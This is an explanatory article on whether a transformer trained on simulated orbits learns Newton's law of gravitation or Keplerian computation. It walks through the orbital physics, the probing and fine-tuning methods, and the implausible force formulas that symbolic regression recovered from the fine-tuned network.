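# Predicting orbits without Newton's force law: what transformers trained on planetary motion learn

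## Background: two ways to predict a planet

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn to predict the positions of planets from their earlier positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained one on simulated orbits until its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then briefly trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, but its predictions were poor and did not fit any sensible law of gravitation.

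Two later papers follow up on that result. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) ask why the force law did not appear, and vary how positions are fed into the network and how much of the past it can use. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeat the orbital experiment and argue that the extra round of training on forces changes the network and so spoils the measurement. Kepler and Newton, in the first paper's title, stand for two ways of predicting a planet's position, and part of the dispute is over which one a network has learned.

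### Kepler's laws and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler derived his laws from the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, especially those of Mars. He published the first two in 1609 and the third in 1619.

Under Kepler's first law, each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two foci. The distances from any point on the ellipse to the two foci add up to the same total. The semi-major axis, $a$, is half the ellipse's longest diameter and gives the size of the orbit. The eccentricity, $e$, measures how flattened the orbit is, and ranges from 0 for a circle to close to 1 for a very elongated orbit. Under the second law, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves fastest at perihelion, its nearest point to the Sun, and slowest at aphelion, its farthest.

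The third law relates the size of an orbit to its period $T$, the time the planet takes to go round once. The square of the period is proportional to the cube of the semi-major axis. For the Sun's planets the constant of proportionality is 1 if one measures $T$ in years and $a$ in astronomical units:

$$T^2 = a^3$$

The astronomical unit (AU) is roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The International Astronomical Union's Resolution B2 of 2012 defines it as exactly 149,597,870,700 metres. NASA's *Orbits and Kepler’s Laws* lists Saturn's period as 10,759 days, or about 29.5 years. By Kepler's third law, Saturn is therefore about 9.5 AU from the Sun.

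These laws are enough to predict a planet's motion. Someone with a long record of its past positions can fit an ellipse to them and use the second law to work out when the planet will reach each point on the ellipse. This method, called Keplerian computation, uses the whole past path and involves no forces or masses.

Isaac Newton started from force. In his law of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other along the line between them with a force of size

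$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ is the mass of the planet, $m_2$ the mass of the star and $r$ the distance between them. $G$ is the gravitational constant, for which NIST's *Newtonian constant of gravitation* gives $6.67430 \times 10^{-11}\ \mathrm{m^3\,kg^{-1}\,s^{-2}}$. A planet at twice the distance feels a quarter of the force. Newton's second law of motion then connects force to movement: force equals mass times acceleration. Dividing the gravitational force by the planet's mass gives the planet's equation of motion,

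$$\frac{d^2\mathbf{r}}{dt^2} = -\,G m_2\,\frac{\mathbf{r}}{r^3}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the arrow from the star to the planet, $t$ is time, and the left-hand side is the acceleration. The minus sign turns the acceleration back towards the star. The cube in the denominator is still an inverse-square law, because the arrow on top already has length $r$. The planet's own mass $m_1$ has dropped out, so it hardly affects the path, although the force itself is proportional to it.

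Newtonian computation predicts a planet's path in short time steps. Each step calculates the planet's present acceleration, uses it to update the velocity, and then moves the planet accordingly. In one day the Earth travels about 2.6 million kilometres, and the Sun's gravity pulls it about 22,000 kilometres away from the straight line it would otherwise have followed. The calculation uses only the present state, which is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so earlier positions add no further information.

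Newton's theory also reaches quantities that Kepler's laws leave out. The constant in the third law turns out to depend on mass:

$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 a^3}{G\,(m_1 + m_2)}$$

A planet 1 AU from a star four times as massive as the Sun therefore completes its orbit in half a year. Astronomers can also use the formula to calculate a star's mass from its planet's orbit, and NASA describes it as the basis of most measurements of the masses of distant objects, including black holes. The same force law also applies when a single ellipse can't describe the motion, such as when several planets pull on one another.

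For one planet and one star, however, the two theories predict the same positions. Newton's law yields Kepler's ellipses, and one can also derive the inverse-square law from Kepler's laws. So a model that predicts such orbits perfectly might be doing either computation, or another one that gives the same positions.

### How a transformer predicts the next position

A transformer of this kind is a sequence model, trained to predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. In a language model, the items are tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. To treat an orbit the same way, Vafa and colleagues divided each axis of the plane, from −50 to 50 AU, into about 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU (a little over two million kilometres) wide. A planet's position becomes two tokens, one for the bin of its $x$ coordinate and one for that of its $y$ coordinate, and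 the model predicts the next tokens from the earlier ones. For example, if the Earth is at $x = 0.98$ AU, its $x$ token is bin 3568; a week later it has moved to about $x = 0.95$ AU, and the token is bin 3566.

The network first looks up each token in a table that assigns it a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The lists then pass through twelve layers, whose central operation is attention. For the current token, the network computes a weight for every earlier token and adds up their lists in those proportions. The list for the latest point of an orbit can therefore combine information from the previous step and from half a revolution ago. The context length sets how many earlier tokens the network can use for one prediction. The network computes a probability for each bin from the output of the last layer. To forecast a longer arc, one appends the predicted position to the sequence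 and runs the network again.

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest round of training. The network starts with random parameters. At each point of each training orbit, an algorithm compares the predicted probabilities with the bin the planet actually occupied and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that bin more probable. Nobody gives the network a force, a mass or an ellipse at this stage. If the network learns to compute any of them, it is because they help predict the next bin.

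Fine-tuning continues training from the pre-trained parameters, for a shorter time and with a new output. Here, the experimenters train the network to output the true force at a few points of an orbit, then have it predict the force at the remaining points. Many different force functions fit those few points. The functions that a learning algorithm tends to produce in such a situation make up its inductive bias.

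The embeddings start out random too. Bins 3568 and 3569 are neighbours in space, but before training their embeddings are no more alike than those of two bins on opposite sides of the Sun, as Liu and colleagues point out. Any spatial order has to come from training, and a linear probe tests how much of it the embeddings contain. The probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers in a bin's embedding by a weight and adds up the products. The weights are chosen so that the sum is as close as possible to the bin's true coordinate.

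Researchers apply the same method to activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a particular orbit. To look for force, they leave the network's parameters unchanged, fit the probe's weights to the true force at many points, and test them on orbits not used in the fit. They keep the probe simple deliberately. Internò and colleagues warn that a more powerful probe may compute the force itself, in which case its success is not evidence about the network.

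The usual score for such a fit is $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variation for which the fit accounts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The $y_i$ are the true values, such as a planet's $x$ coordinate each week, the $\hat{y}_i$ are the fitted or predicted values, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. A perfect fit scores 1, and predicting the average every week scores 0. Because $R^2$ uses squared errors, a score near 1 can make a fit look more accurate than it is. An $R^2$ of 0.99 means the typical error is a tenth of the spread (the standard deviation) of the true values, and reducing it to a hundredth requires an $R^2$ of 0.9999.

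Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a table of numbers. A program builds expressions from the variables and operations such as multiplication, inversion or the sine, scores each expression against the table, and prefers those that combine a small error with few symbols. If the table lists $m_1$, $m_2$, $r$ and the true force for many planets, a successful search finds that the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. If the table instead lists the forces that a network predicted, the formula is an estimate of the law of gravitation implied by those predictions. The search returns a formula even when the numbers follow no short law, so a strange result may not be a rule that the network computes.

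### Prediction, representation and use

Researchers can use these tools to test whether a network trained on orbits predicts well, whether it represents force internally, and whether it uses force when it learns a new task. The answers to these three questions can differ, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

Predictive accuracy is the easiest thing to test, because it only requires comparing the network's predicted positions with the true positions on orbits that were not in the training data. But a network could score well using Keplerian computation, Newtonian computation, or a patchwork of rules that resembles neither.

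The standard way to test whether a network represents the force is a linear probe, which tries to recover the force from a weighted sum of the network's activations. Even if the probe succeeds, the network may not use the force to make its predictions. A planet's acceleration depends only on its position and the mass of its star, so a network that tracks these for some other purpose may have activations from which a weighted sum gets close to the force. Vafa and colleagues add that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a probe cannot establish which of them the network relies on. A failed probe does not rule out that the network represents the force, since it might do so in a form that no weighted sum recovers.

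Researchers fine-tune a network on forces because they can only find out what it uses in a new task by giving it one. Scientists would use such a model as a starting point for further problems, so on this view its extrapolation from a few examples is what matters. Success would mean that the network carries over what it learned about orbits in a form that suits Newtonian problems. Failure is harder to interpret, because the activations may contain the force at every step while fine-tuning settles on some other combination of numbers that fits the few labelled points just as well but is wrong everywhere else. Internò and colleagues also object that fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the network that fails is no longer the one that pre-training produced.

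The two groups add to the confusion by using the term "world model" differently. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states together with a rule that assigns each input its state, and say a network has learned it if the network extrapolates according to those states. Liu and colleagues use the term for the mechanism that governs the data, and look for it with linear probes. They also describe the 2025 result of Vafa and colleagues as showing that gravitational force did not emerge in the network's internal representations. But Vafa and colleagues tested how the network behaved after fine-tuning, and presented this as an alternative to examining its representations. Both groups may be right about what they measured, and a success on one test would not by itself overturn a failure on the other.

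Simulated orbits are useful for separating these questions because the experimenters know the true law. They also know the masses, velocities and forces at every instant, so they can check a predicted position, a probe's reading or a fine-tuned network's force against the true value. If the network fails, they can test whether the task was possible by giving the true state to a comparison model, called an oracle. Models of proteins or gene regulation cannot be checked this way where researchers are still looking for the underlying principles. Liu and colleagues argue that if a general-purpose network cannot recover the simple, long-established laws of classical mechanics, there is little reason to trust it to discover unknown ones.

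## What the orbit data contain and what accurate prediction requires

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues trained their transformer on 10 million randomly generated solar systems, each with one star and between one and ten planets. The star has between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the Sun. Each planet has between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$ solar masses, or from about a thirtieth of the Earth's mass to slightly more than Jupiter's, with each tenfold range equally likely. Semi-major axes lie between 0.3 AU, inside the orbit of Mercury, and 42 AU, well beyond Neptune. The eccentricities follow a distribution that the astronomer David Kipping fitted to known planets of other stars. They average about 0.22, compared with 0.017 for the Earth, so the simulated orbits are on average much more elongated than the Earth's.

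Each system becomes one sequence of 1,000 observations. An observation is the position of one body at one moment and takes two tokens, so the 10 million sequences contain 20 billion tokens. A special token at the start gives the time between moments, which is a week in half of the sequences and six months in the other half. The team found similar results with a single fixed interval. The sequence then lists the positions of all the bodies at the first moment, their positions one interval later, and so on. If a sequence contains one planet and its star, it covers about 500 moments, which is less than ten years at weekly intervals or 250 years at six-month intervals. With ten planets, it covers at most 100 moments.

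The network has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It went through the training set 25 times on eight Nvidia H100 processors, which took days, according to Liu and colleagues. Vafa and colleagues also tried feeding in the coordinates as continuous numbers and training on the squared error, but the bins worked better.

The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another. This pull is small because planets are much lighter than their star, and calculating it for millions of systems would take a lot of computation. Each planet therefore moves as if it were alone with its star, so every path in the data is an ellipse. The main text of the paper describes the paths as simulated with Newton's laws of motion, while its appendix describes a program that solves Kepler's equation. Both methods give the same path for a lone planet,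 though solving Kepler's equation doesn't involve calculating forces.

Kepler's equation converts a time into a place on the ellipse. If $t$ is the time since the planet last passed perihelion and $T$ its period, then

$$\frac{2\pi t}{T} = E - e\sin E$$

where $E$ is an angle that marks the planet's place on the ellipse. No simple formula gives $E$ directly, so a program starts from a guess and improves it until the two sides agree. The position, measured from the star with the $x$ axis pointing at perihelion, is then

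$$x = a(\cos E - e), \qquad y = a\sqrt{1-e^2}\,\sin E$$

For a planet with eccentricity 0.5, a quarter of a period after perihelion, the left-hand side is $\pi/2$, or about 1.571, and the solution is $E \approx 2.021$. The planet is at $x = -0.935a$ and $y = 0.780a$. It has moved 140 degrees around the star in a quarter of its period because it moves fastest when it is closest to the star.

Gravity affects this calculation only through the period, which depends on the star's mass. If the appendix describes the program correctly, the program never computes a force or an acceleration. A network that reproduced it exactly would be performing Keplerian computation.

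### How accurate the predictions are

The network's $R^2$ is more than 0.9999 on systems that were not in its training data. Vafa and colleagues also published its mean squared errors on 200 such systems, alongside those of two crude predictors. One always predicts the planet's average position over its orbit, and the other repeats an earlier position.

| Predictor | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
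|---|---|---|---|
| Average position on the orbit | $7.53 \times 10^{-2}$ | $5.53 \times 10^{-2}$ | $1.39 \times 10^{-1}$ |
| Previous position | $1.16 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.37 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.04 \times 10^{-2}$ |
| Transformer | $1.90 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.56 \times 10^{-8}$ | $3.74 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The transformer's error is about 6,000 times smaller than the previous-position predictor's at one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps. The 100-step comparison is rough because the uncertainty in the transformer's error, $\pm 3.37 \times 10^{-5}$, is nearly as large as the error itself. A few badly predicted orbits therefore probably account for much of that error.

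The paper's text and caption describe this test differently. According to the text, the network received the first 50 steps of each orbit and then predicted 1, 5 and 10 steps further. According to the caption, the predictions started from position 500 in the sequence and went 1, 5 and 100 steps ahead. The second row is puzzling under either description. A planet moves about five times as far in five steps as in one, so if the predictor repeats the last position it received, its squared error should grow about 25-fold, but the published error grows by a factor of 1.2. If the predictor instead uses the true position one step before the target, the error should hardly grow, yet after 100 steps it is about 350 times larger.

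The units of the errors are also unclear. They can hardly be square AU, because each bin is 0.0143 AU wide, and rounding a coordinate to the middle of its bin already causes a mean squared error of about $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ square AU, almost 900 times the transformer's published error. The results for the two crude predictors suggest that the errors refer to positions divided by 50 AU, so that the grid runs from −1 to 1. The first entry in the table would then correspond to a typical deviation of about 14 AU along each axis, which is reasonable for planets that orbit at up to 42 AU. In square AU, the same entry would correspond to a deviation of only 0.27 AU, far too little for such orbits. If the positions were divided by 50 AU, which the paper does not confirm, the transformer is typically off by an estimated 0.007 AU, or half a bin, after one step and 0.3 AU after 100 steps.

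Even crude predictors reach a high $R^2$ on these orbits. The ratio of the published one-step errors gives an $R^2$ of about 0.998 for the predictor that merely repeats the previous position. A slightly better predictor would ignore gravity and assume that the planet keeps moving in a straight line at its present speed. For a planet on a circular orbit 20 AU from a Sun-like star, with half-year steps, this predictor would miss the next position by about 0.025 AU, less than two bins, and its $R^2$ would be about 0.999998.

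Straight-line predictions fail on tight orbits. When sampled every six months, the Earth alternates between opposite sides of the Sun, so a straight line through its last two positions misses the next one by 4 AU. Straight-line predictions also fail over 100 steps at almost any distance from the Sun. The network's results on long forecasts and close planets are therefore better evidence than its overall score that it has learned how orbits curve.

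### Which masses and forces the positions determine

The input contains positions and a time interval but no masses, though one can work out the star's mass from it. A planet at distance $r$ from a star of mass $M$ accelerates at $GM/r^2$, so measuring the acceleration and distance from the positions gives $M$. Kepler's third law gives the same answer with less arithmetic. A planet with a semi-major axis of 4 AU and a period of 4 years has $a^3/T^2 = 64/16 = 4$, so its star has four times the mass of the Sun.

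The planet's own mass, $m$, cancels out of this acceleration. Two planets of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$ solar masses that start at the same place with the same velocity around the same star follow the same path and produce the same tokens, but the force on the second is 10,000 times as large. The positions determine the force per unit of mass but not the force itself, and more orbit data would not help. Someone who knew the orbit perfectly and guessed that the planet's mass was in the middle of the range, $10^{-5}$ solar masses, would be wrong by more than a factor of ten half the time. In their force experiments, Vafa and colleagues supplied the missing factor by labelling forces on the orbits concerned.

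This assumes that the simulation treats the planet's mass as negligible. If it uses the combined mass $M + m$ to set the period, as the full version of Kepler's third law does, one planet's orbit still gives only the sum of the two masses. The planet's mass has only a slight effect, since a planet of $10^{-3}$ solar masses shortens its own period around a star of one solar mass by about 0.05 percent.

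The cancellation is a problem if a world model is defined as a rule that assigns each input its state. For one planet and its star, the state in Vafa and colleagues' tests consists of six numbers: the planet's mass, the star's mass, two components of relative position and two of relative velocity. Planets of different mass can produce identical inputs, so no rule can recover the full state from the input. The other five numbers can be worked out from the positions, so the cancellation would not explain a network's errors in those.

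Astronomers learn a planet's mass from its pull on something else, such as a moon, a passing spacecraft or the star itself. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used data that reflect such pulls. The data give the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every 30 minutes for 30 years. In the real solar system these bodies attract one another, so Jupiter's mass can be inferred from the motion of its moons. The network has one adjustable number for each body, which plays the role of its mass and is learned during training along with the other parameters. The motions fix only the ratios between the masses. The network divides the total interaction on a body by that body's number to get its acceleration, so doubling every number and every interaction would leave the accelerations unchanged. Lemos and colleagues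 removed this freedom by setting the Sun's number to 1.

Vafa and colleagues ran a version of their own experiment in which the missing mass can be recovered. They trained a transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies, each with between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, and gave the positions relative to the centre of mass, the balance point around which both bodies move. The heavier body stays closer to this point, and the two distances are in inverse proportion to the masses:

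$$m_1 d_1 = m_2 d_2$$

Suppose the bodies circle at 1 AU and 3 AU from the balance point with a period of 80 years. The first body is three times as massive as the second because it is one third as far from the balance point. The bodies are always 4 AU apart, so by Kepler's third law their combined mass is $4^3/80^2 = 0.01$ solar masses. Their individual masses are therefore 0.0075 and 0.0025 solar masses, and the force between them follows from Newton's formula.

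This version gave nearly the same results as the main experiment, including poor results on Newtonian tasks. The planet's hidden mass is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the network failed. However, a network may fail to find a quantity that the data determine in principle, and this is a real possibility when the coordinates are rounded.

### How much acceleration is left after rounding

Newtonian computation needs the acceleration, and the simplest way to get it from positions is the second difference. One takes the planet's latest movement and subtracts the movement before it:

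$$(x_{i+1} - x_i) - (x_i - x_{i-1}) = x_{i+1} - 2x_i + x_{i-1}$$

If the planet moved 8 bins to the right last week and 7 bins this week, the second difference is −1. For a planet that covers only a small part of its orbit in one step of length $\Delta t$, the second difference over both axes together has a length of about

$$\frac{GM\,\Delta t^2}{r^2}$$

The table below shows the results of this formula for a star with the mass of the Sun, converted into bins of 0.0143 AU. These values are calculated from the published settings and do not appear in any of the papers.

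| Distance from the star | Weekly steps | Half-yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AU (Earth) | 1.0 bin | formula does not apply |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter) | 0.04 bins | 26 bins |
| 30 AU (Neptune) | 0.001 bins | 0.8 bins |

The Earth's acceleration changes its displacement from one week to the next by 0.0145 AU, almost exactly one bin. Rounding can shift each coordinate by up to half a bin, so an acceleration calculated from three consecutive positions has a typical error of 0.7 bins along each axis. The Earth's acceleration is therefore only just detectable from three weekly positions. Jupiter's is nearly twenty times smaller than the rounding error, so the same calculation would give mostly rounding error.

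Over a longer stretch the acceleration becomes easy to see, because the second difference grows with the square of the time between positions. Three positions of Jupiter ten weeks apart give a second difference of nearly 4 bins instead of 0.04. Fitting the whole sequence also averages out much of the rounding. The most extreme case in the data is a planet at 42 AU observed every week. Its second difference is less than a thousandth of a bin, and 500 weeks cover only about 13 degrees of its orbit. But halfway through that stretch, the planet is 0.26 AU, or 18 bins, from the straight line between the two ends.

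The same arithmetic applies to the version with two bodies of similar mass, where gravity is much weaker. In the example with a combined mass of 0.01 suns, the second difference of the separation is about 0.0006 bins at weekly steps and 0.4 bins at half-yearly steps. Both masses can be recovered in this version, but only from a long record.

Half-yearly steps raise the opposite problem for planets on tight orbits. A planet 0.3 AU from a star of one solar mass has a period of about 60 days, so it completes about three orbits between observations. A single Newtonian step of six months would be meaningless, so the network would have to follow the planet through many smaller steps, which is hard to do in twelve layers. A Keplerian computation avoids this by adding 3.04 revolutions to the planet's place in its cycle. Few planets are affected, since only about 2.5 percent of those in the training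 data have periods shorter than a year.

A program that predicted a planet's next position from only its last two rounded positions and its exact acceleration would carry over the rounding errors in both positions. After rounding its answer to a bin, it would be off by about 0.7 bins along each axis. If the published errors refer to positions divided by 50 AU, the transformer is typically off by only half a bin, so it must be using more than two earlier positions.

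A network that uses a long record of the orbit is not necessarily Keplerian, even though Keplerian and Newtonian methods are usually told apart by how much of the past they need. Instead of fitting an ellipse to the record, the network could use it to estimate the planet's velocity and the star's mass precisely and then take one Newtonian step.

### Why an ellipse is enough

For one planet orbiting a star at a known position, a Keplerian computation has to determine five numbers: the ellipse's size, eccentricity and orientation, the time the planet passes perihelion, and the period. A Newtonian computation also needs five: two components of the planet's position, two of its velocity, and the star's mass. Either set can be converted exactly into the other, so both methods can make the same predictions about these orbits.

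Keplerian computation predicts every token correctly, except when a planet is close to the edge of a bin or the sequence is still too short to determine the ellipse. It works because the data contain only elliptical orbits, with no planet bending another's path and no body escaping its star. Training therefore never penalises a network for lacking the inverse-square law.

Systems with several planets have one more regularity, also covered by Kepler's laws, which is that all planets of a star share the same value of $a^3/T^2$. If an inner planet at 1 AU orbits in half a year, the value is 4, so a planet at 4 AU must take 4 years. The period of an inner planet that has completed many orbits therefore helps predict the motion of an outer planet that has barely moved. This value is the star's mass in solar masses, but one can use it without knowing that it is a mass.

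Fitting an ellipse may even work better when the coordinates are missing their last digits. Liu and colleagues, who compared the methods used by networks with long and short contexts, consider it more robust to noise than using a force to calculate the orbit step by step.

However, a network trained to predict the next token does not necessarily apply Kepler's method well. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer of almost the same size, with the same 7,000 bins, on 100,000 systems of one planet and one star. Its input again omitted the masses and velocities. In one version they also trained it to output the planet's angular momentum, which is proportional to the rate at which the planet sweeps out area and, by Kepler's second law, stays constant. The extra training improved the network's long forecasts, even though the forecasts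 did not use the new output. Next-token training alone had evidently left the network room to improve on Kepler's second law. But its training set was a hundred times smaller than the 2025 one, and the larger 2025 network may have had less left to learn.

Methods other than Kepler's and Newton's also work. *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) presents an algorithm trained on the orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Ceres and Jupiter. The algorithm learns a function of two successive positions. An equation built from this function relates any three successive positions, so the last two determine the next. The trained algorithm was then used to predict the path of a device launched from the Earth's perihelion at more than the Earth's speed. According to the paper, it predicts orbits correctly without being given Newton's laws or learning them. Like Newtonian computation,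 it needs only the recent past, but it uses neither a force formula nor a fitted ellipse.

High accuracy on these systems therefore does not show which method a model uses. Vafa (2025) remarks in his own social media summary of the work that Newton did not add much for someone who cares only about orbits. The methods' predicted positions could differ only where no ellipse fits, for instance when two heavy planets pull each other off course, and neither the training data nor the held-out systems contain such a case.

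## The force laws implied by the fine-tuned predictions

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their network to predict forces in two experiments. In the first, it predicted the direction and magnitude of the force on the eight planets of the solar system. In the second, it predicted only the magnitude, for 10,000 random systems. The researchers then ran a symbolic regression on the predicted magnitudes to find out which law of gravitation those values implied.

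### Force arrows for the Sun's planets

Each planet has its own sequence, which lists its positions and the Sun's. The team labelled a random 1 percent of the observations with the true force. If these sequences are as long as the training sequences, each has 1,000 observations, half of them of the Sun. Each planet would then have five to ten labelled points, depending on whether the 1 percent includes observations of the Sun.

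The team trained the network on these points for 10,000 steps to reduce the squared error. They tried several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the network, and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out data. They then used it to predict the force at all the remaining points.

Before the training they divided the forces in each sequence by the largest one, so that the longest arrow had a length of 1. If $r_{\min}$ is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun in the sequence, the length of the arrow at distance $r$ is

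$$\frac{F}{F_{\max}} = \left(\frac{r_{\min}}{r}\right)^2$$

Both masses and the gravitational constant cancel. The network therefore needs only the planet's position relative to the Sun, which it receives as input.

For most planets, the distance hardly matters either, because their orbits are nearly circular. The Earth's arrow always has a length between 0.94 and 1. Only the arrows of Mars and Mercury shrink by much more than a fifth, to 0.69 and 0.43. Internò and colleagues, who rebuilt the fine-tuning data for their replication, likewise found force magnitudes tightly clustered around 1. A network that always predicted an arrow of length 1 pointing from the planet to the Sun would have been nearly right almost everywhere. On a circular orbit, this arrow is the planet's position, measured from the Sun, with its sign reversed and divided by the radius. Someone who knew only Kepler's laws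 could draw it if told that the force points at the Sun.

The network still failed. Vafa and colleagues plot its predicted forces as arrows beside the true ones and call them poor, but don't give an error. The replication by Internò and colleagues measures it. On 50 test sets with systems unlike those in the training data, the fine-tuned network's forces had an average correlation of 0.05 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They were wrong by 82 percent on average. On the solar system itself, the correlation was about zero for the inner planets and about −0.9 for Jupiter, which they interpret as a force that pushes Jupiter away from the Sun. To follow the true force so closely, even with the wrong sign, the output must still track where Jupiter is on its orbit. So at least for Jupiter, the network seems to have kept the direction of the Sun but reversed the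 force.

This makes the failure more basic than a missing law of gravitation. From a handful of examples per planet, the network did not learn to point the force at the Sun, which doesn't require the inverse-square law. For the same reason, success would not have been evidence that the network uses Newton's law. Training a network without pre-training on the same few labels would help show whether pre-training on orbits helped a little, made no difference or did harm. Vafa and colleagues make that comparison for the board game Othello but report none for orbits.

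### Force magnitudes in ten thousand systems

For the second experiment, the team drew 10,000 new systems, each with one planet and one star, from the same distributions as before. They used 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. This time they did not scale the forces within each system, because scaling would have removed the dependence on the star's mass.

Without the scaling, the network needs the planet's mass, which cannot be inferred from the planet's path. The team supplied it indirectly by adding two labelled moments from each test system to the training data. Within one system only the distance changes, so a single known force determines all the others. If the force on a planet is 4 units at 10 AU, for example, it must be 1 unit at 20 AU, whatever the masses. The team made the test even easier by restricting it to the 5,000 moments when the states of the planet and star were closest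 to states in the training data.

The fine-tuning again took 10,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step. If the algorithm drew all the systems equally often, it used each one about 64 times, including the two labelled moments of each test system. The network could therefore have memorised the strength of the force for each test planet, but to use that value it would have to recognise the orbit and adjust the remembered force for the new distance.

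### The search for a formula

The team then used the symbolic regression program PySR to search for a formula that fit 1,000 of the network's predictions. The formula could contain the planet's mass $m_1$, the star's mass $m_2$, the distance $r$ and any constants, combined using addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, the exponential function and inversion ($1/x$). It could have at most 20 symbols. Newton's law needs only eight: four for the variables, because $r$ occurs twice, three for multiplications and one for an inversion.

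PySR measured a formula's error by its absolute distance from each prediction and ignored distances below $10^{-8}$. The team ran the search three times from different random starting points, for 100 rounds each, and chose the formula with the best score. A formula scores well if its error is much smaller than that of a slightly shorter formula, so it can win by improving on a very crude one even if it fits the predictions badly. The paper gives the winning formulas without their errors, so readers can't tell how well they describe the network.

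The team repeated the search on five batches of 1,000 predictions, calling each batch a galaxy. The table lists the five formulas, and its last column shows what each gives for masses in the range of the data.

| Galaxy | Recovered formula for the force | Result for masses in solar masses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\left[1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right]\times\frac{1}{m_2+1/r}$ | Weaker for heavier stars |
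| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | Always 0.5403 |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ | Jumps between 0.54 and 1 |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ | Jumps between −1 and 1 |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | Between 0.54 and 1, the same for all planets of a star |

None of the formulas contains all three variables, and those for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 do not contain the distance. Under those three formulas, the force on a planet in a very elongated orbit is the same at perihelion as at aphelion.

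The formula for galaxy 2 is practically a constant. The heaviest planet in the data has 0.001 solar masses, so $2.19\,m_1$ is at most 0.00219. The cosine of such a small number is almost exactly 1, and the cosine of 1 is 0.5403. From the lightest planet to the heaviest, the result changes by about four parts in a million, while the true force changes by a factor of 10,000 if everything else stays the same. It is odd that PySR returned this formula, since the number 0.5403 would fit equally well with one symbol instead of five. Perhaps the search used a different unit for mass. The formula would then vary with the planet's mass, but still not with its distance.

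The formulas for galaxies 3 and 4 have the opposite problem because they contain the inverse of the planet's mass, which is 100,000 for a planet of $10^{-5}$ solar masses. For such a planet, the sine in galaxy 3's formula goes through a full cycle whenever the mass changes by 0.013 percent, so two almost identical planets can get quite different forces. The formula for galaxy 4 oscillates even faster and gives a negative magnitude for about half of all planets, although the magnitude of a force can't be negative.

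Only the formula for galaxy 1 combines the distance with the star's mass, and its dependence on both is wrong. Its second factor, $1/(1/r + m_2)$, nearly doubles when a planet moves from 1 AU to 40 AU from a star like the Sun, while Newton's force would fall by a factor of 1,600. Doubling the star's mass roughly halves the factor at large distances, but should double the force. The first factor oscillates faster without limit as the distance approaches certain values, such as 0.24 and 3.38 AU, where $\sin(r-0.24)$ passes through zero.

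These calculations assume that $m_1$ is the planet's mass and $m_2$ the star's. Vafa and colleagues introduce the symbols as the masses of "a planet and the sun", in that order, and Internò and colleagues label them the same way. Swapping them would not fix the formulas. Galaxy 5 would then have the nearly constant law, at about 0.86, and in galaxy 1 the second factor would be almost proportional to the distance.

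### One network and five samples

Vafa and colleagues conclude from the table that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each galaxy instead of one universal law. The formulas do not support this conclusion if the appendix describes the procedure correctly. According to the appendix, the team fine-tuned the network once, and the five galaxies are random batches drawn from the same test set. They therefore contain the same mixture of light and heavy planets on close and distant orbits, and the same solar system can contribute points to several of them.

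A fine-tuned network is a fixed function, so its prediction for a planet does not depend on which batch the planet is later put in. It therefore cannot apply one law in galaxy 2 and another in galaxy 3. Its predictions might well follow different rules for close and distant planets, or for heavy and light stars, but each batch would then contain the same mixture of these rules. The differences between the five formulas must come from the choice of points and the random elements of the search.

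The main text and appendix describe one fine-tuned network applied to five galaxy samples. The caption of the published table instead refers to a network fine-tuned to different galaxy samples, which would mean five fine-tuned networks, each of which could have its own rule.

An unstable result is expected from this kind of search if no short formula fits the predictions. Thousands of candidates then have almost the same error, and small differences between the samples determine which one the search selects. Rapidly oscillating functions are more likely to be selected because there are so many of them that one will pass near a good number of points by chance. The constants 8569.2 and 0.48 may just be the result of such a chance fit.

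The conclusion rests on a comparison with the oracle, which is given the true state. The same search returned Newton's law for all five samples of the oracle's predictions. The search can evidently find the law when the forces are accurate, so the network's forces must differ from Newton's by enough to hide it. But the oracle's forces are much more accurate than the network's, so the comparison doesn't show what the search does with inaccurate forces in general. One could test this by adding random errors to the true forces until they are as far off as the network's, then running the five searches again. If they returned five strange formulas, the variety in the table would come from the search. If they still returned Newton's law, the network's errors would have to follow some pattern. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report such a control. Simpler checks would also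 help, such as fitting one formula to all 5,000 predictions, or testing the formula for one galaxy on the points of another.

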